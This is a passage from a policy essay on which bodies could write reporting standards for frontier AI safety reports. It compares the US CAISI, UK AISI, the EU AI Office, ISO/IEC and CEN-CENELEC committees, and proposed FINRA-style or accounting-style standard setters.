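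The notice that disappeared in May was about agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the department gave no explanation. In October, CNA carried a Reuters summary of a report by the news site The Information. The report said that six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to co-manage the centre. The three officials due to move would report to them. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

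The halt in publication was probably only partial. The *Journal* reported in June that Cairncross and others had told the centre to stop issuing assessments while the administration implemented a new executive order on frontier models. On 30 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios asking them to let publication resume (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Yet CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a Chinese model, is dated 8 July, and NIST (2026) posted its findings on 17 July. A letter from the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) quotes a joint British and American evaluation, also from July, of another Chinese model, Kimi K3.

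Khanna complained that the centre no longer published results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. By November the Associated Press was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research, and on 24 November the GLM-5.2 assessment was still the news item on its home page. The reports from after June that are easy to find were about Chinese models. The administration has an obvious reason to publish those, while American labs can expect more discretion under the confidentiality terms of the testing agreements. In late 2024, by contrast, the American and British institutes published joint pre-release tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

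It is still unclear who is in charge. Cairncross, one of the two reported co-managers, lost his job on 19 November, according to IT Brew's *Changes in the White House and throughout the sector*. On 3 December the White House met companies that had signed its voluntary AI accord, and the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* describes no role for the government's own testers in choosing or supervising the auditors.

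The Associated Press reports an argument that the move towards the White House could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible, since the centre had been left out of other decisions. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that a White House programme on AI and cybersecurity, launched in July, named the Commerce Department as a participant but not the centre. But a standard setter needs to be able to publish things that the president's advisers would rather it didn't.

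### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI is the best available evidence that a government can build this expertise quickly. It grew out of a taskforce that the government set up in 2023. The taskforce's chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, wrote that year that the responsible department had only one full-time frontier AI researcher when he arrived. By 2025 the institute had more than 100 technical staff and reported funding of £66 million a year. The Associated Press describes the American institute's budget as about an eighth of the British one, which is consistent with that figure.

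The institute recruited some of its leaders from labs. Geoffrey Irving, who became chief scientist, had worked at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Jade Leung, who became chief technology officer, had worked on governance at OpenAI. Other research leaders came from universities and from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Colleagues from these other backgrounds can check the habits of the lab alumni, which would not be possible in a body that recruited from a single source.

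The British institute's job advertisements in 2025 offered technical staff between £65,000 and £145,000. The top of that range, roughly $190,000, is very high for the civil service but well below METR's lowest advertised salary for researchers. Staff presumably accept the difference because they get early access to models, or because they believe in the work. Some will leave for labs, and the institute does not seem to publish how many have. Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, after he had left office. The government's appointments watchdog told him not to lobby for them, but a junior tester could reasonably conclude that good relations with a lab do not hurt a career.

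UK AISI publishes more than its American counterpart now does. Besides the joint tests, it has issued a report on trends in frontier AI and released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. Such software already sets standards in a small way, because if many organisations run their tests in the same framework, they will tend to record the same things. A reporting rule could then require those records.

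The UK AI Security Institute depends on the labs' cooperation because no law gives it a right to test their models. The labs grant access voluntarily and could stop. The institute also belongs to a government department that wants AI companies to invest in Britain. In February 2025 ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute, said it would not work on bias or free speech, and on the same day announced a partnership with Anthropic on public services. Nobody has shown that such deals influence the test results. But if the institute also wrote reporting rules, a developer that disliked a draft could complain to the minister seeking its investment, and could delay access to the next model the institute wanted to test.

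### The EU AI Office and its scientific panel

The EU AI Office has legal powers the other two lack. It is part of the European Commission, which under the AI Act can demand documents from a developer, evaluate its models and seek access to source code. Since August 2026 the Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act lists the technical documentation that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and the Commission can amend the list as the technology changes. The Commission can therefore already do part of a standard setter's job for one large market.

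The Office has more difficulty with expertise. The Commission put its staff at more than 125 in 2025, but that includes lawyers, economists and people who run research funding. Only one of the Office's units works mainly on AI safety. When the Office advertised for technology specialists in 2024, it offered temporary contract posts on the EU's fixed pay scales. EU staff don't pay national income tax on their salaries, which helps, but the Office can't raise an offer to match a lab's.

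The EU AI Act provides for a scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission's 2025 rules allow up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. They advise the AI Office, help it develop ways to evaluate models, and can formally alert it if they suspect a model poses a systemic risk. The Commission can also appoint panel members to carry out evaluations on its behalf.

Panel members must be independent of any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. They may not take instructions from anyone, and each must publicly declare their interests. The independence rule is stricter than one covering only the companies under review, since "any provider" includes start-ups and many ordinary software firms. It could exclude many good computer scientists, who often advise or found companies. However, the Act sets no cooling-off period for former lab employees, so a researcher could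 in principle resign from a lab, sell her shares and apply.

The panel could give the Office a wide range of advice at low cost, but it can't replace full-time staff. An adviser with a university job has little time to keep up with elicitation methods from month to month. If the Office can't judge conflicting advice, it will tend to follow whoever sounds most confident, who may well be the person who most recently worked at a lab.

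### The case for a public body

The best argument for a public institute is that only a government can compel a developer to hand over a model or records, and a standard setter that knows what the records look like will write better rules about them. In practice, only the EU has this power so far. CAISI and UK AISI depend on voluntary agreements much as METR and Apollo do, though a company would probably be more reluctant to refuse a government.

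Governments also have secret knowledge. Someone judging whether a model could help to build a weapon may need to know which steps are difficult, and for some weapons that information is classified. CAISI set up a taskforce with the NSA, the Energy Department and other agencies to draw on such knowledge. But secrets are hard to put in a public rule. If an agency calls a test result alarming and can't explain why, neither developers nor anyone else can check the claim. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and pushes aside risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

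The third argument is that public officials have a duty to the public, whereas a lab's employees have duties to the lab. But the public duty can be muddled. Under its mission statement, CAISI has to serve as industry's point of contact, secure American dominance of international standards and test American models for danger, and these jobs will sometimes conflict. Congress could use the pending bill to give CAISI a narrower purpose.

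### Who can dismiss the experts

The American centre's troubles raise the question of whether Congress could protect such a body from the president. Congress traditionally did this by creating a commission whose members the president could dismiss only for a good reason, such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025 President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, because keeping her did not fit his administration's priorities. She sued, and in June 2026 the Court sided with the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

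The ruling does not affect CAISI, because its directors never had protection from removal. Burns left two months before the decision. The ruling does matter for anyone who wants a new independent commission to write AI reporting rules. Congress can still give commissioners fixed terms and require a balance of parties, but it can no longer count on a court to keep them in office.

In a May 2025 order on two similar dismissals, the Supreme Court suggested that the Federal Reserve is a special case, partly because of its history and because it is "quasi-private". A new AI regulator would struggle to claim a similar history. The Court had already applied the same line of reasoning to the PCAOB, which oversees accounting firms' audits. Only the SEC could remove PCAOB members, and only for cause, while SEC commissioners were themselves thought to be protected from the president. The Court struck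 down this double protection in 2010, allowing the SEC to remove PCAOB members at will. If the president can now dismiss SEC commissioners as well, he can reach the PCAOB through them.

FASB is harder for a president to influence because the trustees of a private foundation choose its members. The SEC could stop recognising FASB's standards, but it would have to do so openly and then write its own. Whether or not the ruling is good constitutional law, it therefore strengthens the case for putting an American standard setter outside the government.

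### Labs or ministers

A public institute can come to depend on labs for staff or fall under the control of the government of the day, and measures against one danger can make the other worse. Hiring career civil servants reduces an institute's reliance on labs but makes it more dependent on ministers. Staff on short tours from labs can more easily resign in protest, because a lab will take them back.

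In the American case, the evidence of political control is much stronger. Officials and advisers changed the centre's leadership twice in four months, if the reports about Burns are right, and apparently stopped most of its publishing. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk management framework. There is no comparable evidence that former lab employees at the centre went easy on their old employers, though outsiders would be unlikely to see any because the results are confidential.

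The labs defended the centre. OpenAI called for it to have more resources and responsibilities, and the *Journal*'s sources say the company also lobbied officials to preserve the centre's power. This may mean that the centre was too friendly to the labs, or equally that companies prefer a predictable civilian tester to security agencies. In June the government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks on national security grounds, and in August five Democratic senators complained about opaque standards for judging such risks, according to *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). Developers with models to sell have good reason to want published rules, even if they would prefer mild ones.

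A lab alumnus's bias probably points in a fairly steady direction, towards less disclosure or whatever the lab already does, while a government's bias can reverse after an election or a quarrel with one company. In the model by Rush, Smirnov and Wait, uncertainty about an expert's bias can make it better to consult the expert than to let the expert decide. That is a reason to use government institutes as advisers to a standard setter rather than as the standard setter itself, at least where ministers can change an institute's instructions overnight.

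Political control has the advantage that voters can remove a government, whereas they can't remove a lab's former employees from a private board. But elections are an imprecise way to correct a rule about elicitation, and if the standard changed with every administration, readers couldn't compare a developer's reports over time.

### Could they write standards as well as run tests?

NIST could write a good reporting standard because it has expertise in measurement and experience with technical guidelines, and it regularly consults the public. Its draft on automated evaluations is a start. The work would best be done outside CAISI, for example in NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which already runs AI measurement programmes. CAISI's testers, who see unreleased models under confidential agreements, would then advise on the rules without voting on them, which would give them less opportunity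 to shape a rule around one developer's secrets. But developers and readers have little reason to trust that a NIST standard will last while the White House can halt publication by telling officials to stop.

UK AISI is the strongest tester of the three and would be a valuable adviser on elicitation. It has less experience writing rules that companies must follow and lawyers will scrutinize. American developers would also need to accept a British standard, and because they give the institute access voluntarily, it has a reason to avoid upsetting them. It would do better to publish its methods and lend its experts to a standard setter that doesn't depend on the labs' goodwill.

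The EU AI Office could start soonest because it already has the powers, a Code of Practice and an advisory panel. But the Office is part of the Commission, which would then decide what a safety report must contain, inspect the developer and impose the fine. In accounting, FASB and the PCAOB are separate partly to avoid combining these roles. An enforcer may prefer rules whose violation is easy to prove, such as a reporting deadline, to rules that make the report informative. The Office's rules also bind developers only if they offer models in the EU, so they might not cover models that developers use only internally and outside the EU. This gap matters for reports on automated AI research, because the riskiest use may come before any product exists.

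## International and European standards committees

Volunteer committees write most technical standards, and the volunteers' employers usually pay for their time. American accounting abandoned a similar arrangement when FASB replaced the APB in 1973. The main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, still rely on volunteer committees, as do their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC.

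### How SC 42 writes a standard

ISO and IEC set up their joint AI committee, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, in 2017. Its voting members are national standards bodies, such as BSI in the United Kingdom and DIN in Germany, with one vote each. Each national body works out its position in a domestic "mirror committee" of companies, academics and others. The body also nominates experts to the working groups that write the standards, where they speak for themselves rather than for their country. ISO and IEC do not pay these experts, so they or their employers cover the cost.

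| Stage | What happens | Usual length of ballot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proposal | National bodies vote on starting the project, and several must promise experts | 12 weeks |
| Working draft | An editor and the experts write the text | None |
| Committee draft | National bodies send comments | 8 weeks |
| Enquiry draft | National bodies vote and comment | 12 weeks |
| Final draft | National bodies vote yes or no; ISO can skip this stage if the text needs no technical changes | 8 weeks |

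ISO (2026), a list of new projects from April, includes one proposed AI standard on a 36-month track. If the project stays on schedule, the standard will appear in about 2029. The three ballots after the proposal take 28 weeks, less than a fifth of that time. The editor and the experts have the text for the rest.

An enquiry draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If thirty national bodies vote, eight can block the draft, but they can't rewrite it. A body that dislikes a single clause can either send a comment, which the working group may reject, or vote against a standard it otherwise wants.

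The editor usually proposes how to answer each comment, and the working group's convenor decides whether the group has reached consensus. ISO defines consensus as the absence of sustained opposition on important issues, so the convenor has to judge which objections count. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), a report by a Brussels group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that SC 42's convenors included employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and NVIDIA. The report could identify the editors of only seven international standards relevant to Europe's work, and six of the seven editors represented companies, including two from Microsoft.

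### A quality management standard reaches Europe

In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work. If the Commission is satisfied with a standard, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard is then presumed to comply with the matching part of the law.

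One of the standards had to cover quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems within the law. SC 42 had nearly finished a standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, which came out in December 2023. The Microsoft employee who had edited it also became JTC 21's editor for the subject. An unnamed expert on both committees told Corporate Europe Observatory that American technology companies pushed hard for Europe to use the ISO text.

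JTC 21's experts found that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit the AI Act well. The standard deals with an organisation and its processes, while the Act deals with products. The standard also defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. According to the same expert, the ISO definition would have let companies balance human rights against profit, and nobody at SC 42 had challenged it until JTC 21 read it alongside a law.

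That looks a lot like expertise capture through habit. People who manage risks for companies wrote down what they ordinarily mean by "risk", and probably nobody had to lobby for it. A safety report that uses the same definition could discuss a model's threat to the developer's reputation at length and still comply.

JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the ISO text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The European Commission also assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for this part of the Act. On 19 October 2026, the Commission announced that it had cited a European standard, EN 18286, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. This was nearly three and a half years after the Commission's request.

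The companies did not get the ISO text adopted unchanged, even with a Microsoft employee as editor. Some people involved suspected that the delay was deliberate but offered no proof. Opponents of the ISO text could point to a law it failed to meet. They would have had a weaker case against a purely voluntary standard, and an international standard for safety reports might well be voluntary in most countries.

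### Who sits on JTC 21

Unlike FASB, JTC 21 does not publish a membership list, and its code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else attends or whom they work for. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee on their profiles. It added people whom others' posts clearly described as members, and a few more from sources such as conference biographies, for a total of 143.

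| Affiliation | People | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

Corporations and consultancies made up 55% of the sample. The group counts consultants with companies because consultants need not declare which clients they represent. Nearly a quarter of the corporate members worked for American companies, including four at Microsoft and four at IBM.

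The sample covers only part of the committee. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts took part, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts the number at more than 300. If there were 300, the true share of corporations and consultancies could in principle be anywhere from 26% to 78%, depending on whom the search missed. Consultants may be overrepresented in the sample because advertising their membership can win them clients, though Corporate Europe Observatory sees no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online.

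CEN and CENELEC's secretariat did not answer the group's request for a list of participants. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes JTC 21's membership as the broadest ever in European AI standardisation. The two organisations later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that they had done more than usual to inform the public, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter.

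In a January 2025 answer, the European Commission acknowledged that industry still supplied most of the participants. In February 2026 it instead cited a survey by JTC 21's own inclusiveness group, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. The survey results are on an internal platform, so outsiders can't check how many people responded.

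Both counts could be roughly right, because the survey's "independents" may include many of the people Corporate Europe Observatory classed as consultants. Moving all 24 consultants out of the industry group would put 89 of the 143 people, or 62%, outside industry.

Neither count shows who writes the standards. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there keep track of them and at most five write them. A large company can also join through its branches in several countries. One expert recalled people from seven countries voicing similar opinions, which looked like consensus until it emerged that they all had the same line manager.

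The report finds people from Google, Microsoft and Amazon but names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Members of these committees are often specialists in standards or compliance who may never have tested a model for dangerous capabilities. A safety reporting standard written by such a committee could reflect much of the industry's bias while using little of its best knowledge.

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman and proposed that JTC 21 adopt rules like those for the Commission's expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that this would exclude employees of AI providers and deprive the committee of expertise it needs. FASB can require members to leave their old employers because it pays them a salary, but a committee of volunteers can't impose that requirement.

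Publishing members' affiliations would be much easier. European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called on the Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more open (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 27 November 2026).

### Paying for consumers, workers and academics

EU law gives small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and workers a right to representation in European standard setting. Four organisations represent them on JTC 21, and the EU helps pay for their work. According to the European Commission, average annual grants are €1.65 million for small businesses, €1.37 million for consumers, €833,000 for environmental groups and €366,000 for trade unions.

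These grants cover standards for all kinds of products, from toys to machinery. The trade unions' whole grant is about what METR might pay one senior researcher.

The funding has given the four organisations some influence. The small-business organisation convenes the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the consumers' organisation has experts in every working group. But the four have no vote on the drafts and no automatic right to take part at ISO and IEC, where some of the texts originate. A participant from another non-profit said it took nine months just to get access to documents.

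Academics can apply to StandICT.eu, an EU-funded fellowship programme. StandICT.eu's *Following the Fellows* describes the programme's aim as a strong and lasting pool of European standards experts. A fellowship makes participation cheaper, but a researcher who spends months on committee drafts still has less time for the papers her career depends on.

Some businesses share campaigners' concern about the shortage of independent participants. *Making digital regulation work* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) lists unequal participation and influence on the committees among the problems with AI standards. Kilian runs an AI testing company and sits on the board of Germany's AI industry association.

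### Missed deadlines and shortcuts

JTC 21 missed the Commission's original April 2025 deadline for the AI standards by a wide margin. Slides shown at the Council of the EU list the technical difficulty of the work, the time needed for consensus and the many experts who had never drafted a standard as reasons for the delay. Opening a committee to newcomers can slow its work because they have to learn its procedures as well as contribute what they know.

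CEN and CENELEC took several steps to speed up their work on AI standards. On 30 September 2025 their technical boards postponed new AI projects that did not directly serve the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Two weeks later the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. They also allowed a draft to skip the final vote if its public enquiry went well. Comments from the enquiry would then wait for the standard's next version.

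*Speed vs Safety* (2025), an account by the law firm CMS, reports that several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus. CEN-CENELEC stressed that the measures were temporary and that each draft would still go to its working group before the enquiry. But the measures gave the drafters more power. If a consumer group found a serious flaw during the enquiry, the standard could still be published with it.

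In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The late standards were one of the official reasons, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Companies that dislike a rule can therefore benefit from a slow committee even if none of them tries to slow it down.

A Luxembourg government fact sheet on Portail Qualité lists 18 published JTC 21 documents and 35 under development. The committee has finished a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, but its standard on AI risk management is still a draft. EN 18286 is the first of its standards to give companies a presumption of conformity with part of the Act, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026).

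### Two other ways to write a draft

Committees often start from whatever text someone offers. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard setting for years, told Corporate Europe Observatory that companies submit their internal policies because they can easily follow a standard that is close to what they already have. Changing who writes the first draft could therefore matter more than adding a few committee seats.

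NIST began piloting this idea in 2025. Its staff ask the public for input and write "zero drafts", which they pass to standards committees as a starting point. The topics include how to document and test AI models, both of which bear directly on safety reports. A company that wants to change a zero draft has to argue against an existing text, whereas with an open call for contributions its own policy might have become the text.

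But NIST's staff control only the first draft. The committee can rewrite any of it, and its members still include the companies that would otherwise have supplied the text. The pilot also depends on NIST being free to write what its experts think best, and the White House has sometimes interfered with the agency.

The EU kept control of drafting its general-purpose AI Code of Practice away from companies for longer. Independent chairs and vice-chairs led four working groups. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part, and the Commission received 430 submissions in an initial consultation. The chairs published three drafts for comment between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final text in July. The process took less than ten months, but the Code missed its May deadline.

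Developers had special access to the chairs through separate workshops that other participants could not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that big technology companies used their position to weaken the Code. The chairs would have had to talk to developers in any case, because only developers know many of the facts. Publishing a record of the workshops would have let outsiders check which changes followed from them.

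Developers could also refuse to sign. Meta did, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. A company that refuses is still bound by the AI Act and has to show compliance in some other way. Without the Act, the chairs would have needed to please the companies much more.

The Code's arrangement protects the text better than a zero draft does, because its chairs could decide how to handle every objection until drafting ended. But someone has to revise the text after the chairs return to their other jobs.

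### Coverage of a frontier safety report

Existing committee standards deal mostly with how companies manage AI.

| Part of a safety report | Nearest committee standard | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How the company manages risk | ISO/IEC 42001, EN 18286 | What the public gets to see |
| Likely effects on people | ISO/IEC 42005, guidance on impact assessments | How to measure dangerous capabilities |
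| Quality of training data | ISO/IEC 5259 series | What to disclose about frontier training |
| Results of dangerous-capability tests | None specific | Nearly everything |
| Elicitation | None specific | Nearly everything |
| Use of models inside the company | None specific | Nearly everything |

Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. The certificate shows that an auditor found a working system for managing AI, but not whether Anthropic's testers tried hard enough to draw out a model's capabilities.

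The European standards will not fill this gap, because the Commission's request to JTC 21 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses creditworthiness. General-purpose models fall under a different part of the Act, where the Code serves as a substitute until standards exist. SC 42 has had work under way on red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. This is closer to a safety report, but a testing method does not set rules for what to publish afterwards.

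### Can volunteers keep up?

International standards committees probably can't keep up with the parts of a safety report that change fastest. Elicitation techniques can go out of date well before a 36-month standards project ends. European standards take even longer. In October 2026 the European Commission proposed reforms meant to cut the average development time from about six years to four, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026).

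ISO can publish a technical specification, which needs fewer ballots than a full standard. But ballots take up only a small part of the schedule, and the experts would still write in whatever time their employers allowed them.

SC 42 could define basic terms or specify how to report a margin of error. These matters change slowly enough for a committee, and worldwide agreement on them would be worth a three-year wait. But elicitation rules need revision within months of a change in testing methods, which is hard to promise when everyone revising them has another job.

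## New foundations and industry-funded bodies

A permanent body with salaried staff could revise its rules much faster than a committee of volunteers. It would also need steady funding, some power over developers and a way to choose its members. Several people published plans for such a body in 2026, and most of the plans borrowed from one of two existing institutions. The first is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which makes and enforces rules for American brokers. It is a self-regulatory organisation, meaning the industry pays for it and a government agency (here the SEC) supervises it. The second is the accounting board, which writes standards but does not enforce them.

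### Hassabis's plan and the Treasury's version

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Demis Hassabis called for an American standards body like FINRA. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, which the body would oversee. Industry would provide most of the funding, because the body would need world-class technical staff and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis does not say who would appoint them or how many seats the labs would get.

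The body would decide which models count as frontier models, using scores on a set of benchmarks. It would also develop tests for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception, and update them perhaps every quarter. At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release, so they would control the body's access. Once the tests had proved effective, the law would require a model to pass them before its developer could release it in the United States.

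The labs would also help develop the first tests. Hassabis wants the body to eventually become skilled enough to write its own "held-out" tests, which developers never see and so can't tune their models to pass. Starting with the labs' help is realistic, since they know most about elicitation. But he gives no date or trigger for the change, and early choices can outlast the people who made them. In Chakravarthy's account of FASB, an early reading of a vague framework became very hard to reopen. If the labs help define what counts as deception in the first tests, later test writers may keep that definition even when they hide the questions from developers.

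Safety reports are a small part of the plan. Hassabis lists model cards with technical details among the practices the body would encourage. A body that tests every frontier model within 30 days might have little time left to decide what those cards should contain.

The heads of the other leading labs want something different. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei favours a federal agency with power to block releases from the first day, while OpenAI's Sam Altman favours an American-led international forum that certifies countries and companies. Critics cited in the article fear that any of these schemes would entrench the biggest companies, which already have the lawyers and security teams to get through certification.

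The Trump administration was working on its own version. *A FINRA for AI?* (Jeremy Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a plan for a body under the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (Stavros Gadinis, 2026) instead describes the Treasury's body as reporting to a Treasury official. The accounts may refer to different drafts. Neither explains who would appoint the board, write the tests, supply the staff or control access to models.

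The administration then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation for frontier developers, according to two people who had seen it. The Information reported the draft in *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*, whose title indicates that the order has stalled.

### FINRA's board, and a detailed copy for AI

According to *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026), FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 industry governors. Public governors may not have a material business relationship with a member firm, while industry governors must have a current or recent association with one. Member firms elect most of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, mid-size and large brokers.

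Public governors outnumber industry governors by only 12 to 10, so if all ten industry governors vote together, they need just two public governors to win. Nguyen and colleagues mention a concern about "composition drift", in which the public governors' own conflicts of interest change over time and move the board away from public priorities, even though the seat count would stay the same.

Kahn collects several complaints about how FINRA treats the firms that pay for it. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that some large brokers find an occasional multimillion-dollar fine cheaper than proper compliance. In the first year that FINRA could label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labeled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms that handle securities cases, so it may have an interest in the criticism. The complaints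 are also about enforcement, so they provide little evidence about whether FINRA writes good rules.

Thomas, a recent Harvard Law School graduate who had proposed a FINRA for AI in April, supplies most of the detail missing from Hassabis's plan. Independent governors would outnumber industry governors by two or three. Developers would elect the industry governors jointly instead of getting one seat each, making it harder for any single company to push a rule that suits only itself. Governors would serve staggered terms of more than four years, and only the board could remove them.

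A nominating committee with an independent majority would propose each independent governor to the board. The candidate would need separate majorities of the industry governors and the sitting independent governors, and a supervising agency could veto the result. For the first board, either Congress would name the independent governors in the statute or a mixed selection committee would pick them.

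This gives the industry governors a veto over the people who are supposed to outvote them. With five industry governors, three could block any candidate. The independents also have a veto, so the labs couldn't install a favourite, but a nominee who had publicly criticised the labs would probably struggle to win approval. Thomas also wants governors with the temperament of an activist investor, and few of those seem likely to be approved.

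Thomas proposes that governors approve the rules and full-time technical staff draft them, together with committees that include secondees from the developers. He budgets about $1 million a year for each engineer, so CAISI's entire annual budget would pay for ten. He expects full-time staff to become loyal to the organisation and secondees to keep its knowledge current.

That may well be true of the full-time staff. The secondees are a bigger problem, because they would go back to the companies whose reports they had helped to regulate. In the international AI committees, the people who draft the standards seem to matter more than those who vote on them. An independent governor who has never run an evaluation could easily approve a well-written rule on elicitation without noticing what it leaves out.

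Access is the strongest part of the design. Membership would be compulsory for any company with a model trained using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Models would have to pass safety evaluations before deployment, even if the developer planned to use them only internally. Thomas would let the supervising agency set the size threshold, because existing members would have an interest in setting it to suit themselves.

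The agency could also ask for a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and write its own if the organisation failed to respond adequately. Thomas models these powers on energy and securities law. He thinks that without such pressure, the organisation's best strategy would be to satisfy the statute once and then stop.

### Plans that keep the industry further away

Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, would rather copy accounting. He argues that since *Trump v. Slaughter* almost any federal regulator answers to the president, including whichever one would supervise a FINRA for AI. The labs have already set up much of the governance needed. Microsoft's internal review of sensitive uses of AI, for example, has handled more than 1,900 cases since 2019. In his view, the labs still lack a written standard that outsiders can hold them to and auditors who verify that they meet it.

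His model is the IASB. Its predecessor, in his telling a club of the profession's own bodies, gave way to a full-time board because the SEC refused to recognise its rules otherwise. The members' salaries now come from a foundation that they don't control. In 2009 securities regulators gained a say over appointments, through a monitoring board, but no say over the standards. (The monitoring board approves the foundation's trustees, who then choose the members, so the regulators' influence is less direct than Gadinis suggests.)

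If an AI board followed this pattern, trustees would appoint its members, and the members would write the standards with their own staff. Like FASB, the board could hire people from labs as long as they cut their ties. The auditors, not the board, would need access to models. Gadinis doesn't explain what would oblige a lab to grant that access.

Nguyen and colleagues don't object to a body that resembles FINRA and reports to the SEC, but they would divide the work. An organisation that takes no money from AI companies would write the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. The labs would fund shared testing infrastructure, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering consortium that runs AI benchmarks, and could lend engineers to build it. Institutions with a record of serving the public would run the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest pairing RAND, for national security,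 with the Center for Democracy & Technology, for civil rights.

The plan would also have a lab commit in a single agreement to several years of funding and access, including access to unreleased models, so that it could not quietly withdraw either one. The plan reserves board seats for allied governments and public-interest groups, but doesn't specify who would appoint the rest of the board or where the neutral funding would come from.

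Keeping engineers on loan from labs out of specification writing is a good idea, but they could still have some effect on the contents of safety reports through their work on the testing software. That software would influence the reporting rules, as with UK AISI's Inspect, so the specification writers would need some control over its default settings.

| Plan | Who appoints the board | Who writes the standards | Where staff come from | Who controls access to models |
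| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hassabis | Not stated | The body, with the labs' help at first | Technical experts, paid mostly with industry money | Labs at first, the law later |
| Thomas | Industry and independent governors jointly, after the first board | Staff and committees draft; the board and the supervisor approve | Salaried experts and secondees from developers | The law |
| Gadinis | Trustees, if it follows accounting | A full-time board | People who have given up their affiliations | Not stated |
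| Nguyen and colleagues | Not stated | A separate body without industry money | Career evaluators; labs may lend engineers for infrastructure | Multiyear agreements with labs |

### Who pays, and who can make the labs comply

Supporters of the FINRA model mostly argue that it offers more money and speed. Thomas admits that Congress could in theory let an ordinary agency pay an engineer a million dollars, collect fees from industry and skip the slower rulemaking procedures. He points out that Congress has never given a direct regulator this combination but has repeatedly given it to self-regulatory organisations.

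The other side can reply that most of this money is for testing, and that writing standards is much cheaper. Even at Thomas's figure of $1 million per person, seven board members and 30 technical staff would cost $37 million a year. METR recently raised nearly twice that in six months without taking money from AI companies. Donors could therefore pay for a standard setter for a while, but they might lose interest. Donors who own shares in AI companies also aren't neutral.

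Those who want to keep industry money out argue that a body will hesitate to anger whoever funds it. Thomas's answer is a levy on companies that provide computing power, within limits set by statute. No lab could then cut its contribution after an unwelcome rule. (Some of those companies, such as Google, also develop frontier models.)

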